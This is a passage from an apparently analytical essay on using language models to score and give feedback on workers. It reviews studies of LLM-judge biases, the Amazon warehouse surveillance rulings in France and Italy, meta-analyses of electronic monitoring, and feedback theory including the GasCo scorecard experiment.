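The bias critics mention most is a preference for longer work. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes how a model might prefer a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the one command that fixes the fault. In recent work on essays, however, models were mostly less sensitive to length than people were. In Rangel and Davalos's data, human scores correlated much more strongly with length (0.73) than the models' scores did (0.42). *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a similar difference in one collection of essays, but in another the model was somewhat more sensitive to length than people were. An employer can't assume a bias in either direction and has to check on its own kind of work.

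The evidence on style is stronger. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote correct answers in informal or non-native English and told two models to ignore style when grading them. Both still marked the informal essays down, one by 1.9 points out of 10 and the other by 1.2. Answers in mathematics and programming lost little or nothing, presumably because a model can check whether $x = 4$ however casually the student writes it. The test used only 20 essay questions and two fairly old models.

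A larger study with newer models found almost no penalty for non-native style but a clear one for cautious wording. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, rewrote 504 research papers to sound more or less confident without changing their content, then had six models review them. Every model gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, between 1.3 and 7 times as often. The preference was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. The same model agreed with human reviewers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other, so a system can pass the usual test of accuracy and still have this bias.

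This kind of error is worrying for people who give advice. "Probate usually takes about six months, but a disputed will can take much longer" is a better answer than "Probate takes six months", but a model that rewards confidence would nudge advisers towards the second. The European call centre in the previous section labelled words like "maybe" as a habit for agents to reduce. That is reasonable if the agent knows the answer, but harmful if nobody knows it.

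Models also tend to favour text that a model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this on 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots became common and on versions rewritten by language models. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Simple fixes, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, reduced the bias by 17–63%. The study covers hiring and older models, but annual self-assessments are similar to résumés. If a manager uses a chatbot to summarise and rate them, employees who wrote theirs with the same chatbot may have an advantage.

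### Harsh and lenient models

Two graders can rank people identically while one gives everybody ten points less. This difference doesn't matter for coaching, but it matters a lot when there is a pass mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score the same 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points, although all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Scores also shifted, by as much as 133 points, in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company. A firm that updates its model could therefore see scores fall across its whole staff even if their work hasn't changed.

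Running the model several times and averaging the results made the scores more stable but no more accurate. Comparing the model's scores with human scores on a few dozen essays and correcting for the difference worked much better. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update caught four of the five shifts.

Models also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In Rangel and Davalos's study, essays that human raters gave a 6 got an average of 4.0 from the models, and those with a 1 got 2.15. A scorer like this would make an outstanding adviser look only decent and could fail to identify the one who most needs help. The strongest commercial models may be better. On a subset of 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, though the margin of error is wide with so few essays. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*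 (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between an AI's marks and a human's on handwritten university exams, though the AI was more generous by about two-thirds of a mark.

### Why more data does not remove bias

Scoring every call reduces the random error that comes from sampling, as the previous section calculated. It does nothing about an error that the system makes systematically. If $b$ is the bias, $p$ the rate at which the system flags calls and $n$ the number of calls, the average squared error of the measured rate is

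$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while the first stays where it is.

Suppose software checks whether a call-centre agent confirmed each caller's identity, and it wrongly flags 3% of her calls because it mishears her accent. That produces about 3 false flags a month if it scores a sample of 110 calls, and about 66 if it scores all 2,200. If she really forgets the check on 1% of calls, or 22 a month, then with every call scored, three-quarters of the flags in her file will be false even if the software catches every real mistake.

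Scoring more calls also makes the bias more likely to decide comparisons between people. She and a colleague might both quote the wrong fee on 10% of their calls, while the software's false flags raise her measured rate to 13%. With a sample of 110 calls each, she would look worse than him in roughly three months out of four, compared with about half the time if the scorer were fair. With all 2,200 calls, she would look worse almost every month, and anyone reading the figures would reasonably conclude that she made more errors than he did.

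Managers have biases too, but their biases differ, so an agent who works under several managers over the years gets some protection. One scoring system applies the same bias to everybody in the firm. However, a large set of scores makes a bias easier to find, provided that somebody compares a sample of the verdicts with the recordings, and a developer can correct one system more quickly than an employer can retrain fifty managers. Asking the model to be fair is not enough. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added fairness instructions for eight models, the share of reversed verdicts fell by at most about four percentage points, and for one model it rose slightly.

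### Working to the score

All these errors would occur even if staff ignored the score. Once the score affects their pay, they have a reason to change how they work. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Effort is limited, so a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose an adviser has ten units of effort to divide between speed, $s$, and care, $c$. A unit of speed is worth 1 to the firm and a unit of care is worth 2, because careful advice prevents expensive mistakes. The firm scores only speed. Then

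$$\text{score} = s, \qquad \text{real value} = s + 2c, \qquad s + c = 10$$

| Speed | Care | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An adviser who moves from the first row to the second raises her score by 60% and cuts her real value to the firm by 20%, but the dashboard shows only the higher score. She may be acting in good faith, believing that the score reflects what the firm wants.

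Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer in this position may do better with a weaker reward for the measured task, or even a fixed wage. The employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. This is a strong reason to use a partial score only to help people develop, where they have less incentive to favour speed. A more accurate measure of speed would not help, because the speed score in the example is already perfect.

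Supporters of AI scoring can reply that the real problem is unmeasured work, some of which language models can now assess. This makes the problem smaller than it was with a stopwatch, but advisers can still score well by sounding caring when they aren't. The adviser's interests and the firm's would match if the firm could score care correctly and give it twice the weight of speed. In practice, the model scores signs of care in a transcript, and some of those take little effort to produce. An adviser can say "I completely understand how difficult this must be" on every call without understanding the caller's situation.

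Pressure on one measure doesn't always damage the others. At the European call centre, calls became shorter while customer satisfaction rose slightly, though trainers there used the data for coaching. A survey in AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) is less encouraging. Among Singapore business leaders who had changed how they evaluate staff, 75% rewarded how often people use AI, while 63% gave more weight to critical thinking. Software can easily log how often someone opens a chatbot, but anyone can raise that figure by generating drafts nobody needs.

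### Teams and shared credit

Scoring individuals is harder when they produce something together. Suppose two advisers would each close 10 estates a month alone but close 26 as a pair, because one is quick with forms and the other is good with grieving families. If either left, the total would fall by 16. Crediting each adviser with 16 gives a total of 32, more than the 26 they close. More data won't settle how to divide the credit for the six extra estates, because the advisers could close them only by working together.

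Software usually gives credit to whoever the record names, such as the person who closed the file. Helping a colleague is then, in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, a task with a weight of zero, and the time it takes lowers the helper's own score. An experienced adviser who spends an hour a day answering colleagues' questions takes six or seven fewer nine-minute calls, so her figures fall while her colleagues' figures improve.

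An employer could score the whole team instead, so that everyone benefits when one member helps another, but each person would then get little reward for their own effort. In a team of ten that shares a bonus equally, someone who adds £100 to it receives £10, and someone whose slacking cuts it by £100 loses only £10. The employer could also use a language model to search the team's messages for people who answer questions, but it would miss the help that people give in person.

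AI assistants make it harder still to tell whose work a score describes. In the same survey of 200 Singapore leaders, which the software company monday.com commissioned, 63% said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution. Peh and colleagues, who have designed a test of how well people work with AI, model the problem with what they call the AI floor. If $F$ is the chance that a person can do the human part of a task, and $c$ is the chance that the AI's unedited answer passes anyway, the chance of a pass is

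$$P = c + (1 - c)F$$

If a skilled employee has $F = 0.9$ and a weak one has $F = 0.3$, their pass rates differ by 60 percentage points when the AI's own answer never passes. When the AI's answer passes 80% of the time, the skilled employee passes 98% of tasks and the weak one 86%. The difference is then only 12 points, and the score mostly measures the AI.

A client who receives a good report may not care who wrote it, and an employer can reasonably reward the result. But who did the work matters when the employer has to decide whom to train, whom to promote, or whom to trust with a case that the AI gets wrong. Peh and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that the AI can't pass alone and testing people's understanding with the assistant switched off. An examiner can do this, but an employer can't choose its clients' problems to suit the measurement. Chris Jordan, a regional manager at monday.com,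 suggests looking at who framed the problem, who challenged the AI's output and who made the final call. This seems more practical for ordinary work, although people would soon learn to leave a record of having challenged the output.

### Managers are unreliable too

Defenders of automated scoring can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that managers' ratings are also poor. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, studied two groups of more than 2,000 managers, each rated by seven people, including bosses, peers and subordinates. Only 21–25% of the variance reflected the person being rated, according to the summary in *selection tests work better than we think they do*. In a later analysis of supervisors' ratings, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, more than 49% of the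 variance came from the rater and a little over 27% from the employee's general performance, so an annual rating may reflect the supervisor more than the employee.

Researchers disagree about how bad this is. The traditional estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same person is about 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts it at 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and advises against using one average for all work. Lance (2008) argues that researchers have been too quick to treat differences between groups of raters as bias. A boss sees whether a manager meets her targets and a subordinate sees how she treats people, so they can disagree and both be right.

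Comparisons between AI and managers can easily be skewed in either direction. Disagreement between two managers should be compared with disagreement between two models, but a vendor can instead point out that its own system gives the same call the same score every time. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the typical agreement between two models was 0.53, against 0.745 between human raters. It would also be unfair to conclude from this that managers are more consistent than AI, because those raters were scoring essays against a rubric, which is much easier than rating a colleague's whole year from memory.

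In a fair comparison, the AI and the managers would assess the same work with the same rubric and background information, and the managers would have as much time as the firm would pay for in practice. The researchers would check both sets of assessments against evidence that neither had produced, such as whether the quoted fee was correct or whether the client had to call back. They would report false flags separately for different accents and groups, and repeat the test after each model update and again once pay depended on the scores. None of the studies here does all of that. The Omega Corp experiment comes closest, since it compared AI with managers at their normal workload and measured how much money employees later collected. That tested how useful the feedback was, but feedback could be just as useful from a system whose scores were too inaccurate to decide bonuses.

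## When feedback becomes surveillance

Automated feedback requires recording the work. A recording that shows an adviser forgot to mention a fee also shows how long she paused, how she sounded late on a Friday and how often she was away from her desk.

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people by someone who wants to influence or control what they do. It overlaps with feedback, since a manager who listens to an adviser's calls every week and then coaches her is doing both. Calling something surveillance does not settle whether it is wrong. For example, a widow about to act on advice about a will has good reason to want somebody to check the advice.

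### Where to draw the line

Whether feedback becomes surveillance depends less on who sees the data than on whether the person or program receiving it has power over the worker. If only the adviser can open her scores, she can use them as a runner uses a stopwatch, but that changes when her manager can see them too. She loses nothing by asking a trusted colleague to listen to her worst call. A ride-hailing driver, however, can lose a benefit because of a score that no manager has looked at.

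How the employer uses the data is a better guide, because people lose bonuses or jobs because of that use. But the use may not be settled when the data is recorded. An adviser has to decide today whether to admit on a recorded line that she isn't sure of the answer, and a director who hasn't joined the firm yet may decide what happens to that recording. Judging by use also leaves out the harm that observation does by itself. A camera outside the toilets is intrusive even if the employer uses it only to keep the corridor safe.

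The amount of data collected is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether feedback has become surveillance. A teacher who films a whole lesson for her coach shares an hour of detail, but she is not under surveillance in any sense that would worry her. Yet one line about an employee's illness in a manager's notes can do more damage than a month of keystroke counts.

The last consideration is the right to refuse. Employers tend to conflate the right to ignore feedback with the right not to be monitored. The conference reviewers at ICLR could ignore the AI's comments on their reviews. An adviser can usually ignore advice too, but she usually can't stop the phone system from recording her. Even when advisers are free to refuse recording, they can feel pressure to accept it, because if 95 out of 100 agree, everyone will wonder about the other five. But compulsory assessment isn't always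 objectionable. A trainee pilot can't refuse to have an instructor watch her in the simulator, and few trainees would want to.

Whether feedback becomes surveillance depends mostly on how the data can be used and who can see it. A workable test is whether someone with power over the worker could use the data against her, now or later, without her agreement. By that test, Co-op's call scoring is surveillance as well as feedback, because managers receive the pass and fail marks, even if every manager so far has used them kindly. Almost any workplace record, even the holiday calendar, would also count, so surveillance is a matter of degree. The employer can reduce it by giving fewer people access, ruling out more uses and keeping the data for less time.

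### Why feedback systems drift

Critics of automated feedback argue that it tends to become surveillance whatever the employer intends. Their argument has three steps, each partly right: good feedback needs detailed data, collecting that data requires continuous recording, and someone will find new uses for the data once the employer has stored it.

Useful advice needs detail about a particular piece of work. Nobody can tell an adviser which sentence confused the client without knowing what the adviser said. A long history of someone's work adds much less. At Omega Corp, the Asian debt collector, the AI produced its gains from five calls per employee per day.

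The second step is the weakest. By the earlier sampling arithmetic, a few calls a day are enough to catch an ordinary bad habit, and checking every call mostly helps with rare mistakes and rankings. Continuous recording is common in call centres because the phone system records everything anyway and software has made the recordings cheap to analyse. An employer who wanted only to coach could leave most of them unanalysed.

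The third step depends on how long the data lasts. Suppose there is a chance $q$ each year that somebody in the firm finds a new use for a set of stored records. If the chance stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one new use over $t$ years is

$$1 - (1 - q)^t$$

With $q = 0.1$, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 65% over ten years, 0.9% over 31 days and 0.2% over a week. The real chance is probably higher for data that is easy to search and already sorted by employee, as most performance scores are.

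### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's French warehouses are the best-documented case of the same data being used for both coaching and discipline. Workers there carry scanners that log the items they store, pick and pack. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, investigated after press reports and employee complaints. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes how the company used the scans to manage orders in real time, to find workers who needed help or could move to a busier task, and to plan shifts, train staff and appraise each employee weekly. Supervisors could see each worker's figures for the past 31 days.

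Three indicators caused most of the argument. The first, which the company called "Stow Machine Gun", flagged any item that a worker stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous scan, on the theory that hurried storage produces errors. The second flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and the third flagged gaps of one to ten minutes.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the CNIL's decision, Amazon sent a worker an "awareness letter" to discuss whether she needed retraining if she built up too much idle time or her performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next. Disciplinary sanctions did follow such letters. Amazon said idle time was usually due to a technical fault, a worker who hadn't mastered the task, or unauthorised breaks. For somebody struggling with a new task, the letter might have been helpful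 feedback, but it was also a possible first step towards punishment.

In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. It accepted that the business needed close tracking to meet its delivery targets, but ruled all three indicators unlawful because workers might have to justify every short interruption. It found a month of detailed figures on everyone excessive, because weekly totals for each worker were enough for appraisal and training. The fine also covered failures to inform temporary workers properly and faults in the video surveillance. Amazon disagreed, and a spokesperson quoted in Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024) called warehouse management systems "industry standard" and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency.

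Amazon won a good part of its appeal. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national court rulings, reports that on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled the three indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* sets out the court's reasoning. The speed flag served to find storage errors and did not pressure anyone to work at a particular pace. The idle-time flag appeared only after ten minutes without a scan and did not govern workers' legal breaks. Shorter gaps counted only just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court upheld the complaint about data storage, because Amazon had kept every indicator for 31 days, for purposes ranging from advice to appraisal, without showing why it needed each one for that long.

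So the court objected to stockpiling the data but largely accepted the monitoring. Limiting storage is a sensible response to worries about reuse, but it would not have stopped the letters. A rule that reacts when performance drops by 10% in a week needs only weekly totals, which the CNIL had recommended keeping. Storing less data limits what a manager can reconstruct about someone's day, but it does not prevent data collected for coaching from being used for discipline.

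The Italian authority, the Garante, found a case in which the conversations themselves became the record. Garante's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) describes an Amazon platform, linked to the attendance system, that prompted managers to talk to employees after an absence, on a birthday or on the anniversary of their contract. One trigger was the Bradford Factor, which penalises short, frequent absences. In its usual form it is

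$$B = S^2 \times D$$

where $S$ is the number of separate absences and $D$ the total days missed. Ten single days off score 1,000, while one absence of ten days scores 10.

After each talk, the manager could type notes into a free-text box. At the Passo Corese warehouse near Rome, which employs about 1,800 people, inspectors read notes on slipped discs, a dying father and a sister's brain tumour. Managers also recorded who had gone on strike, and one wrote that a worker was heavily unionised and that their behaviour needed monitoring. Operations managers could read the data on everyone at their site. Amazon's policy was to keep the data throughout a worker's employment and for up to ten years afterwards.

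The Garante ordered the company to stop using these notes at once, along with the images from four cameras near toilets and break areas. It did not find that anyone had lost pay or a job because of a note, and its investigation was still open. Amazon told Reuters that it was examining the measure "with the utmost attention" (*Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data*, 2026). After a worker complained that a member of the security staff had entered one of the bathrooms, Amazon was able to identify the person. Here the camera images were reused in a worker's favour, but the Garante treated this as proof that the cameras could identify anyone who went in.

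Neither case involved a language model. The French indicators were simple timers, and Italian managers typed the notes themselves. A model that summarised every coaching session would produce similar notes without anyone typing them, and the notes would be easier to search for the word "strike".

Employers can also use performance data to set the next target. The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* covers a November 2026 event on a European Parliament report, for which workers described opaque algorithms that kept raising what Amazon expected of them. Management denied monitoring individual employees. That denial is hard to reconcile with the French case, in which the court described indicators for individual workers, though the inspections there date from 2019 and the systems may have changed. If the workers are right, anyone who improves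 after useful feedback will then face a higher target, which gives workers a reason to hide some of what they have learned.

### Private feedback and deletion

The most promising reply to the drift argument is that an employer could show the feedback only to the worker, or delete the data once she has used it. Both measures are technically easy but have drawbacks.

If the system tells only the adviser that she gave a client the wrong deadline, the client may never find out. A law firm could hardly defend a design that detected bad legal advice and hid it from anyone else who could correct it. The firm could send a short list of serious errors to a manager and keep feedback on style and phrasing private. Such lists tend to grow, so staff would need some say over what goes on them. The firm also controls the software, so if an administrator can change the privacy settings, they protect staff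 only as well as the rule against changing them.

Deletion protects the worker better, because nobody can reuse what no longer exists. During the French proceedings, Amazon offered to cut its retention period from 31 days to seven. But an adviser who wants to challenge a score needs the recording of the call it came from, and she may also need it to answer a customer who falsely accuses her of rudeness. She is worst off if the firm deletes the recording but keeps the score, because the score can still count against her and she can no longer show that it was wrong. The firm can avoid most of these problems by deleting both together, after a fixed period in which she can dispute the score or save the recording.

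An employer can therefore resist the drift toward surveillance, but only by giving up some oversight and some useful history. Few will do so without a deliberate decision, because storing everything is easier and the people who configure the system don't bear the risk.

### What monitoring does to people

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have examined electronic performance monitoring. Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they did find that it increases stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and reached much the same conclusions. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

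Siegel and colleagues report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people ($0.11^2 \approx 0.012$). If an employer monitored half its staff, and stress followed a bell curve, about 54% of the monitored half would have above-average stress, compared with 46% of the rest. Siegel and colleagues argue that even this matters, because people can spend many hours a day under monitoring for years. Their point about exposure is fair, but it depends on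 the strain lasting or building up, and people might also get used to being monitored.

Results vary widely around these averages. For stress, the true effects differ between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with slightly lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings. The way an employer monitors people probably matters more than whether it monitors them at all.

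The figure for counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking online or working more slowly than agreed, needs the most careful interpretation. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees see monitoring as distrust and withhold effort in return. However, all but one of those samples came from the field, where employers may well install monitoring because people were already slacking, and a correlation can't show which explanation is right.

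These numbers have other limitations. Three-quarters of the samples on performance came from laboratories, where participants had no job at stake. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. In field studies the correlation with performance was 0.04, though the interval still included zero. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and both meta-analyses predate feedback written by language models.

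### Why the feedback trials found gains

The gains in the feedback trials described earlier don't contradict the null results on monitoring, because those trials tested something else. Most monitoring studies compare people whom a system watches with people it doesn't. At Omega Corp the company recorded everybody's calls, and only the source of the advice differed. Write $R$ for the effect of being recorded and $A$ for the effect of advice, and assume that the two simply add up. The comparison between AI and managers is then

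$$(R + A_{\text{AI}}) - (R + A_{\text{manager}}) = A_{\text{AI}} - A_{\text{manager}}$$

The effect of recording cancels out, so the AI's advice would still show a 12.9% advantage whether recording has no effect, as the meta-analyses suggest, or is somewhat harmful. The result is therefore not a reason for employers to start recording people, and is more relevant to those who already do so and give people nothing useful in return.

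Siegel and colleagues compared studies in which the monitoring system gave feedback with studies in which it did not. Their figures suggest that feedback makes monitoring harder to bear.

| Outcome | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (5 samples) | −0.31 (2 samples) |
| Stress | −0.02 (11 samples) | 0.27 (4 samples) |
| Performance | −0.02 (21 samples) | 0.05 (6 samples) |

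A correlation of 0.27 with stress is no longer trivial. In the half-monitored workforce above, about 61% of the monitored staff would have above-average stress, compared with 39% of the others. Monitoring combined with performance targets also correlated with lower job satisfaction (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without targets), though the figure with targets again comes from only two samples.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Every no-feedback sample for stress and satisfaction came from a laboratory, while nearly all the samples with feedback came from real workplaces. Overall, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories. The setting alone could therefore account for more than half of the gap in stress, and the rest of the gap is based on four samples. The comparison is a reason to measure strain in future trials, but it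 is too weak to support much more than that.

The kind of feedback probably matters too. Siegel and colleagues point out that a monitoring system may only display something like the amount of work done, which gives people little insight into how to improve. A counter that shows an agent she is six calls behind puts pressure on her without helping her catch up. Feedback from a language model can include advice on how to explain probate in half the time, which might make the monitoring feel worthwhile. But it also covers what she said and how she said it, so it could feel more intrusive than a counter. The next section discusses whether people mind being watched by a machine more than by a person.

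Monitoring used only for coaching could plausibly avoid the damage, but almost no research has tested this. Siegel and colleagues planned to do so but found too few studies of monitoring for development to draw any conclusions about stress or satisfaction. They found only two studies that measured performance, and the average correlation between monitoring and performance was zero.

### Complying, altering and resisting

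People also decide how far to comply with a system that watches them. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, in three waves. Workers who felt more closely watched by algorithms trusted the system less, thought it less fair and worried more about their privacy. These views influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

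Surveying workers in three waves makes it easier to see which attitudes came first, but it can't prove that surveillance caused them. The study measured intentions, and a worker who intends to resist may not do so if they need the income. Crowdworkers also have no manager nearby who could explain a strange score, so office staff might react less strongly, or they might have more to lose by objecting.

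The researchers use "decontextualization" to mean the sense that a system judges data cut off from the circumstances that produced it. Among workers who felt this strongly, surveillance reduced trust and perceived fairness more than it did among other workers, but it raised privacy concerns less, presumably because a number without context feels unjust but not very personal.

If that is right, employers have a problem, because the obvious way to correct an unfair score is to add context, and collecting that context can be intrusive. A note might say that an adviser's calls ran long because she was in pain, or that she missed two days to look after her father. Amazon's managers in Italy had collected a lot of this kind of information. Letting the worker decide what to add would avoid some of the intrusion, but she would then have to choose between explaining a low score and keeping her family's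 troubles private.

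## Effects on autonomy and motivation

An adviser who has to choose between explaining a low score and protecting her privacy has already lost some control over her working life. Psychologists call this kind of control autonomy, which can mean either discretion, the freedom to decide how to do one's work, or the sense of acting by one's own choice. A worker can have one without the other. An adviser who follows a strict script may feel free because she thinks the script is good, while a colleague who can run her calls as she likes may feel controlled because she keeps wondering how the system will score each sentence.

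Automated feedback can reduce discretion without anyone announcing a new rule. If the system fails every call where the adviser first mentions the fee after five minutes, the adviser has to bring it up early, even if the client has just started to cry. Experiments, though, mostly measure how much autonomy people feel they have, because a questionnaire can capture that in a minute.

### Information and control

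The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory on the idea that people need autonomy, a sense of competence and connection to others. When work meets those needs, people tend to have more intrinsic motivation, the drive to do something because it is interesting or worthwhile in itself. Extrinsic motivation comes from outside factors such as pay, praise or fear of dismissal.

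According to the theory, feedback supports intrinsic motivation when a person experiences it as useful knowledge about her work (informational feedback) and weakens it when she experiences it as pressure to reach a particular result (controlling feedback). A comment such as "You never said how long probate would take" is informational in a note that only the adviser sees, but it will probably feel controlling in a file that decides her bonus. An employer can't make feedback informational just by calling it coaching. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, cite earlier studies in which the presence of an evaluator could undermine people's autonomy, even with no reward or punishment at stake.

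The theory doesn't imply that controlling feedback always lowers output. Someone who has lost interest in her job may still take 60 calls a day if her pay depends on it. The harm is more likely to appear in work that nobody scores, or in a resignation a year later, and short experiments are bad at measuring either.

### Attention to the task or to oneself

In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 measured effects of feedback on performance, from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. Researchers call this measure $d$:

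$$d = \frac{\text{average with feedback} - \text{average without feedback}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If performance follows a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.41 means that the average person with feedback does better than about 66% of people without it. But 38% of the interventions made performance worse, according to the summary of the review in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026). Some of these negative results are probably due to chance, since a small study can find a negative effect even when the feedback is useful. Even so, feedback fails much more often than most managers would expect.

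Kluger and DeNisi explained these mixed results with feedback intervention theory, in which the effect of feedback depends on where it directs a person's attention. "Tell the client the fee before you ask for a decision" directs an adviser's attention to how she does the task. "You met 41 of the 50 criteria, and the target is 45" directs it to the gap between her work and the standard, which may make her try harder. "You are in the bottom fifth of your team" makes her think about herself, including whether she is good at the job and what her manager thinks of her. The theory predicts that the advice and the target will usually help, and that the ranking is more likely to do harm because worrying about her standing takes attention away from her next client call.

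Kluger and DeNisi thought that feedback on a familiar task could raise performance by more than a full standard deviation if it had good cues for learning and nothing about the self. The emails at Omega Corp, which quoted each mistake and suggested better wording, fit that description fairly well. Leaderboards and labels such as Talent Signal's "pay attention" do not. An employer can produce all of these from the same scores, so the theory is mostly useful for deciding what the system should show people.

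This theory is a rough guide, however, because Kluger and DeNisi developed it from the same studies it explains. Fitting those studies is a weaker test than predicting the results of new ones. Attention is also hard to observe, so when feedback fails, it is easy to decide afterwards that people must have been thinking about themselves.

### Mechanics who could see their own numbers

A supervisor who passes on performance data can leave out what is unhelpful and soften what is harsh, but she can also forget things or play favourites. Bernstein and Li ran a field experiment at a gas utility in the southeastern United States, which they call GasCo, to test what happens when workers no longer depend on a supervisor for the data.

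GasCo's mechanics drive from customer to customer, repairing leaks and appliances and turning the gas on or off. Sensors in their trucks, computers and handheld devices sorted each working day into productive time (travel to customers and work on their jobs), support time (such as training and vehicle upkeep) and nonproductive time (everything else). Only supervisors could see the figures, which they discussed with the mechanics every day.

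Bernstein and Li randomly selected four of the company's 11 work centres. For about nine weeks, the 31 mechanics there received a daily email with a link to the same scorecard that their supervisors saw. The other 92 mechanics did not get the email. Supervisors continued the daily conversations in both groups, so the only difference was direct access to the data.

Nonproductive time averaged 31% of the day, and access to the scorecard cut it by 3.4 percentage points, or 11%, relative to the other centres. Bernstein and Li found no significant increase in productive time. Because productive, support and nonproductive time add up to the whole day, the first two must have grown by a total of 3.4 points. The best estimate is that productive time rose by 2.7 points and support time by 0.7, but both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore did not show a gain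 in productive time, but it did not rule one out.

The mechanics' comments give more support to the view that they were mainly trying not to look bad. A research assistant spent a week working among them as an apprentice and took notes. One mechanic described the aim as to "conform, not excel", and another wanted to "hide in the middle of the pack". A third said his supervisor had understood that good time mattered more than bad time, but the numbers did not reflect this, so the sensible thing was to make sure his bad time didn't stand out.

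The scorecard showed the figures for everyone at the work centre, so when the mechanics gained access to their own data, their colleagues could see it too. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. If being seen by colleagues caused the conformity, a private scorecard might have worked quite differently. Bernstein and Li checked whether mechanics who tend to compare themselves with others responded more strongly and found no clear difference, but they had few people to compare.

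The effect also varied widely between mechanics. The table shows how access changed each group's time, in percentage points of the working day. A survey before the experiment measured the mechanics' motivation and how supportive they found their supervisors.

| Group of mechanics | Nonproductive time | Productive time |
|---|---|---|
| Less supportive supervisor | −5.3 | +9.4 |
| More supportive supervisor | −2.3 | +0.8 |
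| Low intrinsic motivation | −6.7 | +8.3 |
| High intrinsic motivation | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| High extrinsic motivation | −4.6 | +7.9 |
| Low extrinsic motivation | −2.9 | −0.8 |

Mechanics with unsupportive supervisors, low intrinsic motivation or high extrinsic motivation spent significantly more time on productive work. The changes for those with supportive supervisors and those with high intrinsic motivation were not distinguishable from zero. The data seems to have partly replaced feedback from bad supervisors, whose sessions one mechanic called "a total waste of time". But only 51% of mechanics answered the survey. If the response was even across the centres, each result rests on about eight people with access to the scorecard, so the pattern is worth testing again before anyone designs a system around it.

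Self-determination theory suggests a risk for the mechanics who already enjoyed their work, since a public scorecard could easily feel controlling. Their performance did not clearly fall, but the survey measured motivation only beforehand, so it can't show whether they enjoyed the job less by the end of the summer.

GasCo's scorecard showed a mechanic that 35% of his day had been nonproductive but not why, whereas a language model might have suggested a better order for his errands. The study is therefore more useful as evidence of how people respond to unexplained numbers than of how they respond to AI advice. Little depended on these numbers, since bonuses followed company-wide results and could not exceed 2.5% of a mechanic's pay, promotion went mostly by seniority, and all the mechanics belonged to a union. The mechanics still took care not to stand out, and would presumably take more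 care if the figures affected their pay.

### Watched by a machine or by a person

At GasCo, a machine collected the data and people judged it. Two sets of experiments have tested how people feel when a machine also judges the data, and their results conflict.

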